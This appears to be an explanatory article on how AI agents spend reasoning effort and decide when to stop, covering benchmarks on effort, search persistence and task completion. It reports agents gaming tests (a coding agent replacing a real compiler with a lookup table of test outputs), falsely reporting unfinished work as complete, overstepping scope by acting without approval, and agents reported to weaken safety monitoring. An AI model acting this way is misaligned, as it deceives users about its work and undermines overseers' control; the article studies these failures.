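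Martin's figures also show that the price of an improvement can vary. At low effort, Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5 percent of the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, at 5.35 dollars per task. At max effort, it solved 30.9 percent at 19 dollars per task. Each additional solved task cost about 70 dollars, which is cheap if the alternative is paying an engineer for a day.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Fable 5.1 scored about 53 percent at low effort and 61 percent at max, while the cost per question rose from 0.30 to 2.23 dollars. The last step, up to max, raised the cost by 46 percent and the score by about half a percentage point. That gain may not be real, since it is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. If it is real, each additional right answer cost roughly 140 dollars, compared with about 16 dollars over the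 earlier steps.

Upgrading the model can be a better use of money than raising the effort. On another programming benchmark, CursorBench, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Lower prices for repeated input account for part of the saving, but Martin estimates the saving would still have been about 40 percent at the old prices.

### Instructions that cause needless work

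The prompt can undo a sensible effort setting. Martin reports that newer models take instructions such as "verify twice" literally. In a customer support test, that instruction made Claude Opus 5 look up the order twice for every refund. "Be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unnecessary searches of the company's help articles. Developers often add such phrases because an older model was careless, then forget to remove them.

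Anthropic measured the damage from outdated prompt features by planting six of them in a clean prompt, one at a time, and having an automatic audit remove them. With Opus 5.5, the audit reduced costs by 9 percent on average and raised accuracy by about two points. Only part of this improvement came from reducing overchecking, because the planted features also included a pair of contradictory refund rules and an old setting that made the system reject requests altogether.

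An instruction such as "verify twice" in a permanent prompt applies to every task, even when there is little to doubt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends lowering the effort level before trying to reduce thinking through the prompt, because a prompt's effect can depend on its exact wording.

### Starting low and escalating

Ideally, an agent would pick the right effort level for each task before starting. Sun and colleagues asked models to do this. They told the models that extra thinking takes time, costs money and gains nothing on an easy task, and instructed them to choose the lowest level that would still succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This may be because a task's description often reveals little about its difficulty, as when a fault that sounds trivial takes hours to find.

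An alternative is to try every task at low effort first and repeat it at high effort only if the result fails a check. Let the low-effort attempt cost c and succeed with probability p, and let the high-effort attempt cost C. Escalation costs c + (1 − p)C on average, so it is cheaper than always using high effort if

c < pC

If a low-effort run costs 1 dollar and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a high-effort run costs 4 dollars, then trying low effort first and escalating only after a failure costs 2.60 dollars on average. That is 35 percent less than starting with high effort. If low effort succeeds only 20 percent of the time, escalation costs 4.20 dollars on average, which is more than starting with high effort.

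This calculation assumes that high effort costs the same on every task, but the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be harder and more expensive. Suppose high effort costs 2 dollars on the 60 percent of tasks that low effort can solve and 7 dollars on the rest. The average is still 4 dollars, but escalation now costs 3.80 dollars and saves only 5 percent. A developer should therefore set C to the cost of high effort on the tasks that low effort solves, since escalation avoids only those high-effort runs.

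Sun and colleagues calculated from their recorded runs that, compared with always using the highest level, escalation reduced the median model's cost by 25 percent on AIME, 42 percent on GPQA and 16 percent on SWE-Bench Pro without the leaked answers. On Terminal-Bench, it saved money for four of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 percent while its cost fell by 17 percent. Escalation raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost by 88 percent, which can happen only if low-effort runs cost at least 88 percent as much as high-effort ones. In that case, there is little reason to start low.

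These figures leave out the user's time. When Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average US hourly wage, the saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench rose from 5 to 20 percent. The higher figure assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent runs, so the true saving is probably between the two.

The higher success rates are partly the result of having two attempts. On the 113 programming tasks with repeated runs, Sun and colleagues compared escalation with trying twice at the same level:

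| | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, solved | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cost per task | $1.69 | $3.80 | $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, solved | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, cost per task | $3.81 | $10.99 | $17.61 |

Two attempts at extra-high solved the most tasks. For Sol, escalation cost 37 percent less and had a success rate 3 points lower, which is a good trade unless failures are very costly.

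All of this depends on a reliable verifier, the test or judge that decides whether the first attempt succeeded. If the verifier rejects correct work, the user pays for an unnecessary second attempt. If it accepts wrong work, the error is harder to notice. Suppose low effort solves 60 percent of tasks and high effort solves half of the rest, for a total of 80 percent. A verifier that accepts a quarter of the wrong results lowers the total to 75 percent. Costs also fall, because fewer tasks go on to high effort, so a developer who looks only at costs might think the system had improved.

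Good verifiers are hard to build, even for specialists. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote hidden tests for 23 tasks in which agents repaired old software or rebuilt industrial programs. They found 28 defects in their tests and related materials. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let incorrect work pass. One test gave full marks to a fluid simulation program that simulated nothing. The program used formulas printed in the task description and reported a fixed value of zero for an error it should have measured.

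Escalation also assumes that the second attempt can start afresh. This is easy in a test environment, but an agent that has sent the wrong emails can't take them back by retrying at a higher effort level. For actions that can't be undone, it makes more sense to choose the higher level at the start, or to have the agent prepare the action and check it before carrying it out.

### Effort as a credence good

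Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. After a car repair, for example, the customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part. Sun and colleagues argue that effort is a credence good too. A user who pays for extra-high effort and gets a working program doesn't know whether low effort would have produced one. Running the task again to find out usually costs more than the answer is worth, and a single rerun could succeed or fail by chance.

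Users of closed models often can't see the full reasoning they pay for. A provider that charges by the token earns more when its models use more tokens, so it has a financial reason to tolerate waste. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. Verifiable charges would let users confirm that a model generated the tokens they were billed for, but not that those tokens were necessary.

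The comparison with a mechanic isn't exact, because the user chooses the effort level, although the provider decides what each level means and which is the default. The provider also doesn't always gain from extra work. Under a flat monthly subscription, every additional token costs it money, so it might be tempted to supply too little effort. Providers that compete on price also have a reason to reduce waste, which may be why Anthropic publishes advice on spending less.

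The argument is strongest for someone with a single unusual task. A developer with thousands of similar tasks can run a sample of them at two effort levels and compare the results. Differences in cost usually show up quickly, but differences in success rate take longer to measure. If an agent succeeds about 80 percent of the time, the developer needs about 490 independent tasks at each level to estimate the difference to within five percentage points.

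## Search agents that keep going after judging the results useless

A user picks an effort level before the work starts, but an agent may find out only during the work that more effort is pointless. For example, its search index may be out of date, or its search tool may have broken without reporting an error. The agent still gets text back, so it has to notice that the text doesn't help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests separately whether agents notice this and whether they then stop. Most agents notice almost every time but keep searching.

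### A search tool that breaks on purpose

The researchers used HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed. It could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer. If it used all eight without answering, it scored zero.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question's collection. They ran every question under six conditions. The tool worked throughout in one and failed throughout in another. In three, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. In the last, it worked for two results and then failed for good. An agent that always gave up at the first bad result would lose the questions where the tool recovered, and one that never gave up would waste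 its budget where the tool kept failing.

To find out how an agent judged a result, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point and asked the copy for a one-word verdict, useful or useless. The agent never saw the question, so it couldn't change the agent's next action.

The tests covered seven agents, built on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a model trained specifically to search (Search-R1), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Every model whose verdicts were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Most also recognized useful results. When a paragraph with the needed facts first appeared, Haiku and three of the open models called it useful 77 to 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57 percent of the time.

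Yet after judging their search results useless five times in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 percent of questions. Haiku reached that point on 284 questions, and when the harness forced it to answer then, it got 114 right. Without being forced, it answered only one, incorrectly, and on nearly all the others it kept searching until it ran out of actions. The correct answers came from the model's memory, since the search tool had returned nothing useful.

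A wrong answer scores the same as no answer, which favors guessing. Forcing Haiku to answer produced 114 right answers, but also up to 170 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user would have been better off with no answers. The result is therefore better evidence that Haiku should have stopped searching than that it should have guessed.

The researchers asked copies of three small models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it estimated a better chance from answering, so it often kept going without expecting to do better. Answering was also more accurate at the fifth useless verdict in a row, where these models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they answered and at most 7 percent if they continued.

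A simpler explanation is that the basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or the score of zero for not answering. An agent that treats searches as unlimited and without penalty has little reason to stop. The researchers therefore tried giving the agents more information, but first they needed a way to determine what an agent's stopping depends on.

### Comparing agents at the same step

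Suppose an agent always answers at its sixth action. When the tool fails throughout, that is also the moment after five useless results, so the agent seems to be responding to the evidence when it is only counting steps. To separate the two, the researchers compare histories of the same length, such as these two after four results:

- useless, useless, useless, useless
- useless, useful, useless, useless

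The *time-matched contrast* is the probability that an agent answers after an unbroken run of useless results, minus the probability that it answers after the same number of results when an earlier one was useful. An agent that counts steps answers equally often in both cases. An agent that counts useless results in a row answers more often in the first case, because the useful result in the second restarts its count. The contrast averages over decisions made after three to six results and leaves out the last action, when every agent has a reason to answer.

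The researchers checked the measure on simulated agents. The contrast is zero for an agent that always answers at the sixth action and 1 for an agent that answers after three useless results in a row. It is 0.38 for an agent that waits for five useless results in a row, because that agent keeps searching at some of the steps compared. It is zero for an agent that waits for seven, because that agent reaches seven only at the last action, so the measure can miss very patient agents.

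All four open models had slightly negative contrasts when left alone, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative contrast can be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful may be ready to answer. A second analysis separated the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current run of useless ones. In the three smaller models, each further verdict of "useless" lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so a growing run of failures had little effect on whether they stopped.

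### Telling the agent more

The table shows the contrast and the average success over the six conditions for two of the models. Each addition to the prompt except the visible count also included permission to answer from memory.

| What changed | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
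| Budget stated, with a countdown | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Stopping rule stated in words | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Budget and a price per call | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% | not run | not run |
| Harness allows only an answer after five useless results | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered 55 percent of questions before seeing any real results.

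Telling the agents their budget raised success about as much as the harness did, or more, but the agents were responding to the deadline, which success rates at a single budget would not have shown. When a tool failed throughout, the three smaller models gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers at the last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B's calls to a failing tool rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question with no gain in success. Under the harness's rule, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models typically answered at the sixth action with either budget.

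The stated rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two open models answered early regardless of what they had found. Even when the harness wrote the running count into the conversation and asked the agents to weigh continuing against answering, the three smaller models didn't stop, so the problem wasn't simply that they had lost count.

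The penalty per call was 0.05 points, against 1 point for a right answer. The small models still waited for the deadline, but Haiku answered almost every question. On 200 questions it succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent under the harness's rule and 52 percent with neither. Part of this lead comes from fixes to formatting errors that had affected the earlier runs. Haiku stopped about equally often at a given step whether the tool had failed from the start or only later, so the penalty made it answer sooner without making its decision to stop depend on the evidence. For a user who cares only about success at this budget, a sentence stating the penalty still did at least as well as the enforced rule.

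### Letting the harness end the search

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search and lookup tools after five verdicts of "useless" in a row, so the agent can only answer. This design guarantees a positive contrast, so the effect on success is more informative. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Haiku, and by 3.0 to 6.1 points when the researchers repeated the test with the open models on 300 new questions. On a set of true-or-false claims, it rose by 13 to 20 points, because a guess is right half the time.

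Some of this gain comes from making the agent answer before its actions run out. In a control, the harness marked results useless at random, as often as the real verdicts did. This produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B but only about a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The verdicts also don't need to come from a language model, since a simple program that counted how many of the question's words appeared in a result worked about as well.

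Asking for verdicts adds three to five model calls per question, which can cancel the savings from stopping early. The harness can avoid these calls by searching the agent's reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result. This kept the success rate within about a point of the original rule's for three of the four open models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reasoning rarely includes an assessment of the results.

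The threshold of five suited the experiment, because a tool that failed four times in a row never recovered. When the researchers made tools recover after five failures, the rule often gave up just before the first real result:

| | Tool never recovers: alone | Tool never recovers: with rule | Tool recovers after five failures: alone | Tool recovers after five failures: with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
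| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.3% | 41.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 29.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the rule gains 14.6 points if the tool is permanently broken and loses 21.3 if it is about to recover. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule is a net benefit when at least 59 percent of such tools never recover. For Qwen3-32B, the figure is 36 percent. A developer should therefore set the threshold from records of how the real tool fails, which Wald's test would also require.

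An agent can also stop using a tool without giving up on the question. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a slower backup tool that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95 percent of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17 percent. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama's success rate under these conditions from 5 to 22 percent. If a second source exists, disabling the failing tool is better than forcing the agent to guess.

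The researchers acknowledge that they simulated the failures, while real tools may also return partial or outdated results. They did test paragraphs that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Agents were less reliable at recognizing these as useless, and still answered at most 23 percent of questions after judging results useless five times. The researchers also note that they tested the Claude models under fewer conditions, and warn that answers from memory may be outdated or wrong.

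### Searches that couldn't help

Agents also search too much when the tool works. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when further searches use more resources but add almost no correct responses. They wrote a test of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" For these, the correct response is to point out the problem or admit not knowing.

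OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was tested with different limits on the number of searches. Its overall accuracy rose from 57.4 percent with no searches to 60.9 percent with up to three, and was 60.1 percent with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 roughly doubled the cost per correct response. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered it on unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. With search, a model can usually find a page that seems relevant, even when it might otherwise have said that nobody knows.

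Xie and colleagues also report that six models made 70.5 percent more searches than they needed. The absolute excess was small, since the models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. The researchers calculated the minimum in hindsight, by cutting each search sequence short and checking whether the response was still correct. The figure excludes questions that ended in a wrong response, where much of the waste occurred.

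Bad search results made the problem worse. The cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold when models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of current Wikipedia. Few pages state that a question has no answer, so a model that finds none can wrongly conclude that it hasn't searched enough. Reminding models in the prompt that they could decline to answer raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 10 to 13 points and lowered it on answerable ones by less than two.

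Sometimes an agent is right to continue but should search differently. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, which they had to learn by trial and error. Between tasks, seven of the names moved around in a cycle. An agent that had kept notes could use them to find a tool again. Suppose A used to read files but now runs the tool that used to be called C. The agent should try C next, then the old name of whatever C runs now, and so on until it finds the file reader. With complete notes, this takes at most six extra calls, and 4.25 per task on average.

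At high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly all of these tasks, but used 5.6 and 7.5 times as many extra actions as this method would need. Part of the excess is because neither had complete notes when the names first moved. But even when their notes pointed to the next name, Gemini tried it about as often as chance would predict, and Sonnet only slightly more often. With more reasoning, Sonnet ran out of actions less often but didn't follow its notes more often.

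When they failed in this test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always ended the session too early, while Gemini 3.5 Flash always used its whole budget and Sonnet 5 almost always did. A rule that cuts searches short would save money with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 5 but wouldn't help GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Watching for repetition and signs of failure

A harness can check for other signs that more work is pointless. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a system in which one model writes an answer and another criticizes it, for up to six rounds. A program compares the meaning of successive drafts and ends the loop after two revisions in a row change it very little. On 60 questions, this used 38 percent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

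A fixed limit saved even more. Stopping after three rounds cut token use by 53 percent, and keeping the first draft cut it by 86 percent, also without a detectable loss. The rule therefore beat a wasteful baseline on questions where revision added little on average. Having an AI judge score every draft to decide when to stop used 129 percent more tokens than running all six rounds. The rule might also work on a search agent whose notes have stopped changing, but the experiment didn't test this because Shrivastava gave the models their source passages at the start.

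Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSTOP*, try to predict which runs will fail. Their program runs on a laptop alongside the agent and uses each step's lowest token probabilities, its length and how much it repeats the previous step. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the program cut the energy used by failed runs by 15 to 20 percent and lost less than 5 percent of the successes.

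The program predicts failure only weakly. Given one run that will fail and one that will succeed, it identifies the failing one 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, it did no better than guessing. Setting it to stop more runs can increase waste, because stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy it has already used. A program like this is better suited to users who are low on battery than to those who need every answer.

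### Whether stronger models stop by themselves

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* concludes that developers should build the stopping step into the agent instead of relying on a prompt for it. Its results for Claude Sonnet 5 are the best reason to doubt that this will always be necessary. With no help, Sonnet answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result on. But it ran out of budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have stepped in. The rule raised its success on a failing tool from 40 to 51 percent, though the gain over all six conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

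A model can stop early without following the evidence. With a failing tool, Qwen3-32B answered 97 percent of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11 percent with it off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered 47 percent of questions before seeing any real result.

Newer models stop even sooner. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the articles needed to answer a question from a large Wikipedia index and let agents search up to eight times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 searched only two to four times on average, and almost never admitted that they didn't know. Opus answered about 41 percent of the questions correctly and about half incorrectly. Sonnet answered about a third correctly and about 40 percent incorrectly, and usually gave no answer to the rest. The right answers had to come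 from memory. The automatic scoring probably counted some acceptable answers as wrong.

The researchers then had the tool reply that it had found no reliable results. Opus searched about as many times as before, and Sonnet 5.5 searched more. This suggests that the models' persistence was not due to the lack of a sign that the index was useless, though they may have already recognized that from the irrelevant passages. Measuring the time-matched contrast for these models would help settle the question.

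The same experiment also shows that a harness doesn't always have to force an agent to stop. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had ignored their own verdicts in the earlier experiment, but when the tool reported that it had found nothing, they said they didn't know the answer on 97 percent of questions, up from 23 percent. However, Qwen3-32B usually gave up after one such message, which would be too soon if a reworded query could have worked. A real tool would also have to detect its own failures. A fast detector caught only 16 to 37 percent of them, while a language-model judge caught 61 to 71 percent but also rejected the results for about a third of the answerable questions.

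When the two Qwen models stopped also depended heavily on how the search failed. They had searched until they ran out of actions when the results were unrelated paragraphs, but they stopped after about one search, and usually gave a wrong answer, when the passages were irrelevant but plausible. A developer should test an agent on the kinds of failure its own tools produce, then repeat the test with twice the budget to see whether its stopping point changes.

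For now, a limit in the harness is a sensible precaution even with a strong model, since it does little harm if the model stops first. When the agent reaches the limit, the harness should let it switch to another source or report that it found nothing. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 may need more than permission to report that they found nothing. Chandradevan and colleagues instructed them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence, but they did so on only 17 percent of the unanswerable questions.

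## Deciding that a task is finished

A harness can count useless search results or compute a margin of error, but many tasks give it nothing to count. Suppose a user tells an agent to move a program of 400 files to the new version of a library and fix whatever breaks. The agent has to work out from the instruction, and from whatever tests the program has, when the job is done. It can get this wrong in several ways:

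- It converts 310 files and reports that the move is complete.
- It converts all 400 and stops when the tests pass, although the tests never touch half of the program's features.
- It does the job properly, then renames functions and rewrites the documentation, which nobody asked for.

### Stopping early and reporting completion

An AI researcher who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long autonomous jobs found that they often stopped too soon and gave poor reasons for it. They skipped large parts of a task despite strong instructions not to. Sometimes the model checked the exact stopping conditions the researcher had set, found that they weren't met, and stopped anyway, although it could have made more progress. This happened most on large, difficult tasks that nobody had split into pieces, and after a stretch without visible progress.

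These are one person's observations of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and they don't show how often the habit occurs. The habit isn't limited to Claude. In ScrambleToolBench, the test in which tools swapped names, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended the session too early in every run they failed.

The researcher suspected that training was the main cause. Developers often penalize length during training, and a penalty that suits short tasks can teach a model to quit long ones, where progress is slower and harder to measure. Another possible cause is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When a long run reaches that limit, some harnesses end the run, and others replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which makes the task harder. A model trained under these conditions would learn to finish before reaching the limit. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its limit.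 Opus 4.6, which had a much higher limit, did this less, but it sometimes stopped without good reason well before reaching it.

Other people who use these models suggested further causes. The documents that models learn from tend to reach a conclusion. Programs that grade training tasks may also check only part of what the task asks for, so a model can get full marks for doing only that part.

Even an agent with no bias towards stopping would often end large tasks early, because a single wrong decision to stop ends the job. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it has finished at each of 50 points in a job, it will get through all 50 only 36 percent of the time. With 200 such points, it will reach the end about 2 percent of the time. The opposite mistake, doing some part more carefully than necessary, only adds a little work each time. The researcher doubted that this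 asymmetry explained most of the problem, since the models stopped early even when explicitly told to be very thorough.

Whatever the cause, a second opinion makes a false finish much less likely. If a fresh copy of the model must agree before the run ends, and it wrongly agrees a quarter of the time, the chance of a false finish drops to 0.5 percent at each point. The agent then gets through all 50 points 78 percent of the time.

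However, the second copy has to judge the work independently. The researcher noticed that once one copy of a model had written in shared notes that the project was complete, later copies tended to treat it as complete, even when they saw evidence that it wasn't. The second copy should therefore get the original instruction and the current files, but not the notes. For the 400 files, a short program that lists every file still using the old library would be a better check than any model's opinion.

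One reader of the researcher's account argued that an AI that gets tired is less dangerous than one that doesn't, and that the habit of stopping early might mean satisficers arise more naturally than maximizers. But a satisficer works until its result meets its standard, and these models sometimes stopped after finding that their results fell short. The researcher thought the habit was probably slightly harmful because it makes models less useful for work that is hard to check. Reporting unfinished work as complete is also unsafe, even if stopping early is safe.

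### Passing tests that don't capture the task

An agent that works until its tests pass has a clear stopping point, but the tests may cover little of what the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing the tests can diverge from doing what the user wants. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, an agent gets a written specification and tests that it can run repeatedly as it works.

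These visible tests check one feature at a time. The researchers then run hidden tests that mostly combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agent's specification includes a warning that people will use the features together.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the program around the agent chose which version to improve next. Gaps tended to be larger for weaker models and longer tasks. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

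| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, version kept | 97% | 0% | Looks up stored answers to the visible tests |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | Real but incomplete |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Features work alone but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Accepts invalid programs |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that translated programs in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a fake compiler that only looked up those outputs. The search procedure kept the fake because it passed more visible tests. An agent following the rule "continue until the tests pass" would also have accepted the fake.

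Deliberate cheating like this was rare. Agents more often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which usually means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for, but much of the gap is ordinary unfinished work. In both cases, a user who relies on the visible tests gets a faulty program.

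Claude's C Compiler, which Opus 4.6 wrote in a separate project, has a different weakness. It handles valid programs well but often accepts invalid ones, such as a program that calls a function with three arguments when the function takes two. Its developers tested it on more than 900 C programs, all of them valid, so the agent had no test result showing that the job was unfinished. The compiler passed 83.3 percent of the 299 hidden tests. Nearly all of its about 50 failures were among the 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid code. The pass rate is probably generous, because half of the hidden tests came from the same collection that the developers had used.

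Working longer doesn't reliably close the gap. The gap never disappeared during the runs, and the worst cases often got worse. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues let three models improve programs for 100 steps. On tasks to speed up small programs for graphics chips, 74 percent of the attempts raised the visible score without any gain in realistic use, compared with 47 percent on a set of scheduling and packing problems. On the chip tasks, the gap between the share of visible successes and the share of real ones grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

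The chip figures probably overstate the problem, because the realistic measure was the speed of training an entire AI model. If a small program takes up 2 percent of the training time, making it twice as fast is a real improvement, but it saves only 1 percent overall, which hardly matters and is easily hidden by random variation in the measurements.

Adding visible tests that combine features gave mixed results. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop represents about three tests. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of cheating didn't reliably help either. When a review followed every improvement in the visible score, the share of false gains fell from 79 to 59 percent on the chip tasks but rose from 44 to 65 percent on the scheduling and packing problems.

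A developer can use the same design as a stopping check by holding back some tests for the harness to run when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer has to hold back enough tests, because a program that fails in 10 percent of real uses has a 31 percent chance of passing 11 independent tests but only a 0.2 percent chance of passing 59. If the agent learns which hidden tests it failed and tries again, those tests soon become no more useful than visible ones.

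### Work nobody asked for

Opus 4.6 also sometimes did more than a user wanted. A developer of weather forecasting models asked it for help running a model and mentioned that he would run the script on another machine, but the agent prepared to launch it itself. Another time, a bot built on the same model proposed a plan and asked the developer whether it sounded good. He replied that he was busy and said goodbye, and the bot took this as approval. A colleague's agent found that a library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, added a change to the main version and reinstalled it, all without asking.

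The developer admitted that his wording had been unclear in the first two cases. People also tend to remember and share striking cases, so these anecdotes don't show how often agents overstep. Some cases are more serious. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

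Unrequested work can do damage even if most of it is good. Suppose an agent changes 20 lines of a program to make a repair and tidies another 200, and one changed line in 500 introduces a fault. The repair alone has a 4 percent chance of introducing a fault, and the two changes together have a 36 percent chance. The user also has 11 times as much to review.

Some work that the user didn't mention is still part of the job. If the new library renames a function, the agent has to change every file that calls it, including files the user has forgotten about. A useful test is whether the request would fail without the extra step. The request would succeed without renaming the program's own functions for clarity, so the agent should suggest that change in its report instead of making it.

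### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version limits them to pursuing goals that their instructions state or logically require. For work with real consequences, the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must pause for approval.

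The model should stay within the scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish within the scope, or if a wider one would give much better results, it should ask. Within the scope, its actions should be proportionate to the goal and easy to undo where possible. OpenAI lists generating tokens as a side effect, since it can use the user's time and money.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. In another, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so the user can get them back.

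Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same scope and obey requests to stop. This covers cases where an agent finishes but leaves something else running.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model to notice when work should end. If activity keeps growing around a question that is settled in substance, or no human seems to know that a process is still running, Claude may bring the work to an orderly close or seek a person's attention.

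A timer works even when the model doesn't detect a problem, but it can't distinguish a job that is no longer productive from one that is nearly done. The constitution's approach can, but it relies on the same judgement that fails when a model stops early, and such a model could easily decide too soon that the substance is settled. It makes sense to use both, with the timer as a fallback, and to require a check of the actual work before the model may call a question settled.

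OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision also changed the guidance on side effects, according to a release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

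Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It also says that a model should weigh the guidance on side effects against finishing the task quickly and effectively. The model has to decide how to weigh them, so an agent that is unsure whether to continue needs some way to make that decision.

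### Stop, continue or ask

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that the user wants some further piece of work. If it stops and the user did want the work, the user loses S. If it continues and the user didn't, the user loses C. Asking costs k, the price of interrupting a person. On average, stopping loses pS and continuing loses (1 − p)C, so the agent should ask only if

k < pS and k < (1 − p)C

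The two average losses are equal when p = C/(S + C), and each is then SC/(S + C). If an interruption causes a greater loss than that, asking is never the best choice, however uncertain the agent is.

Say an interruption costs 5 dollars, which is about five minutes of the time of someone paid 60 dollars an hour. The other figures below are also only illustrations:

| Possible further work | Loss from wrongly stopping | Loss from wrongly continuing | When to ask |
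|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the same small fault in a neighboring file | $6 | $3 | Never; continue if p is above 33% |
| Change a library that other teams use | $20 | $300 | If p is between 25% and 98% |
| Convert the remaining files, based on a guess about an unclear instruction | $200 | $40 | If p is between 2.5% and 87.5% |

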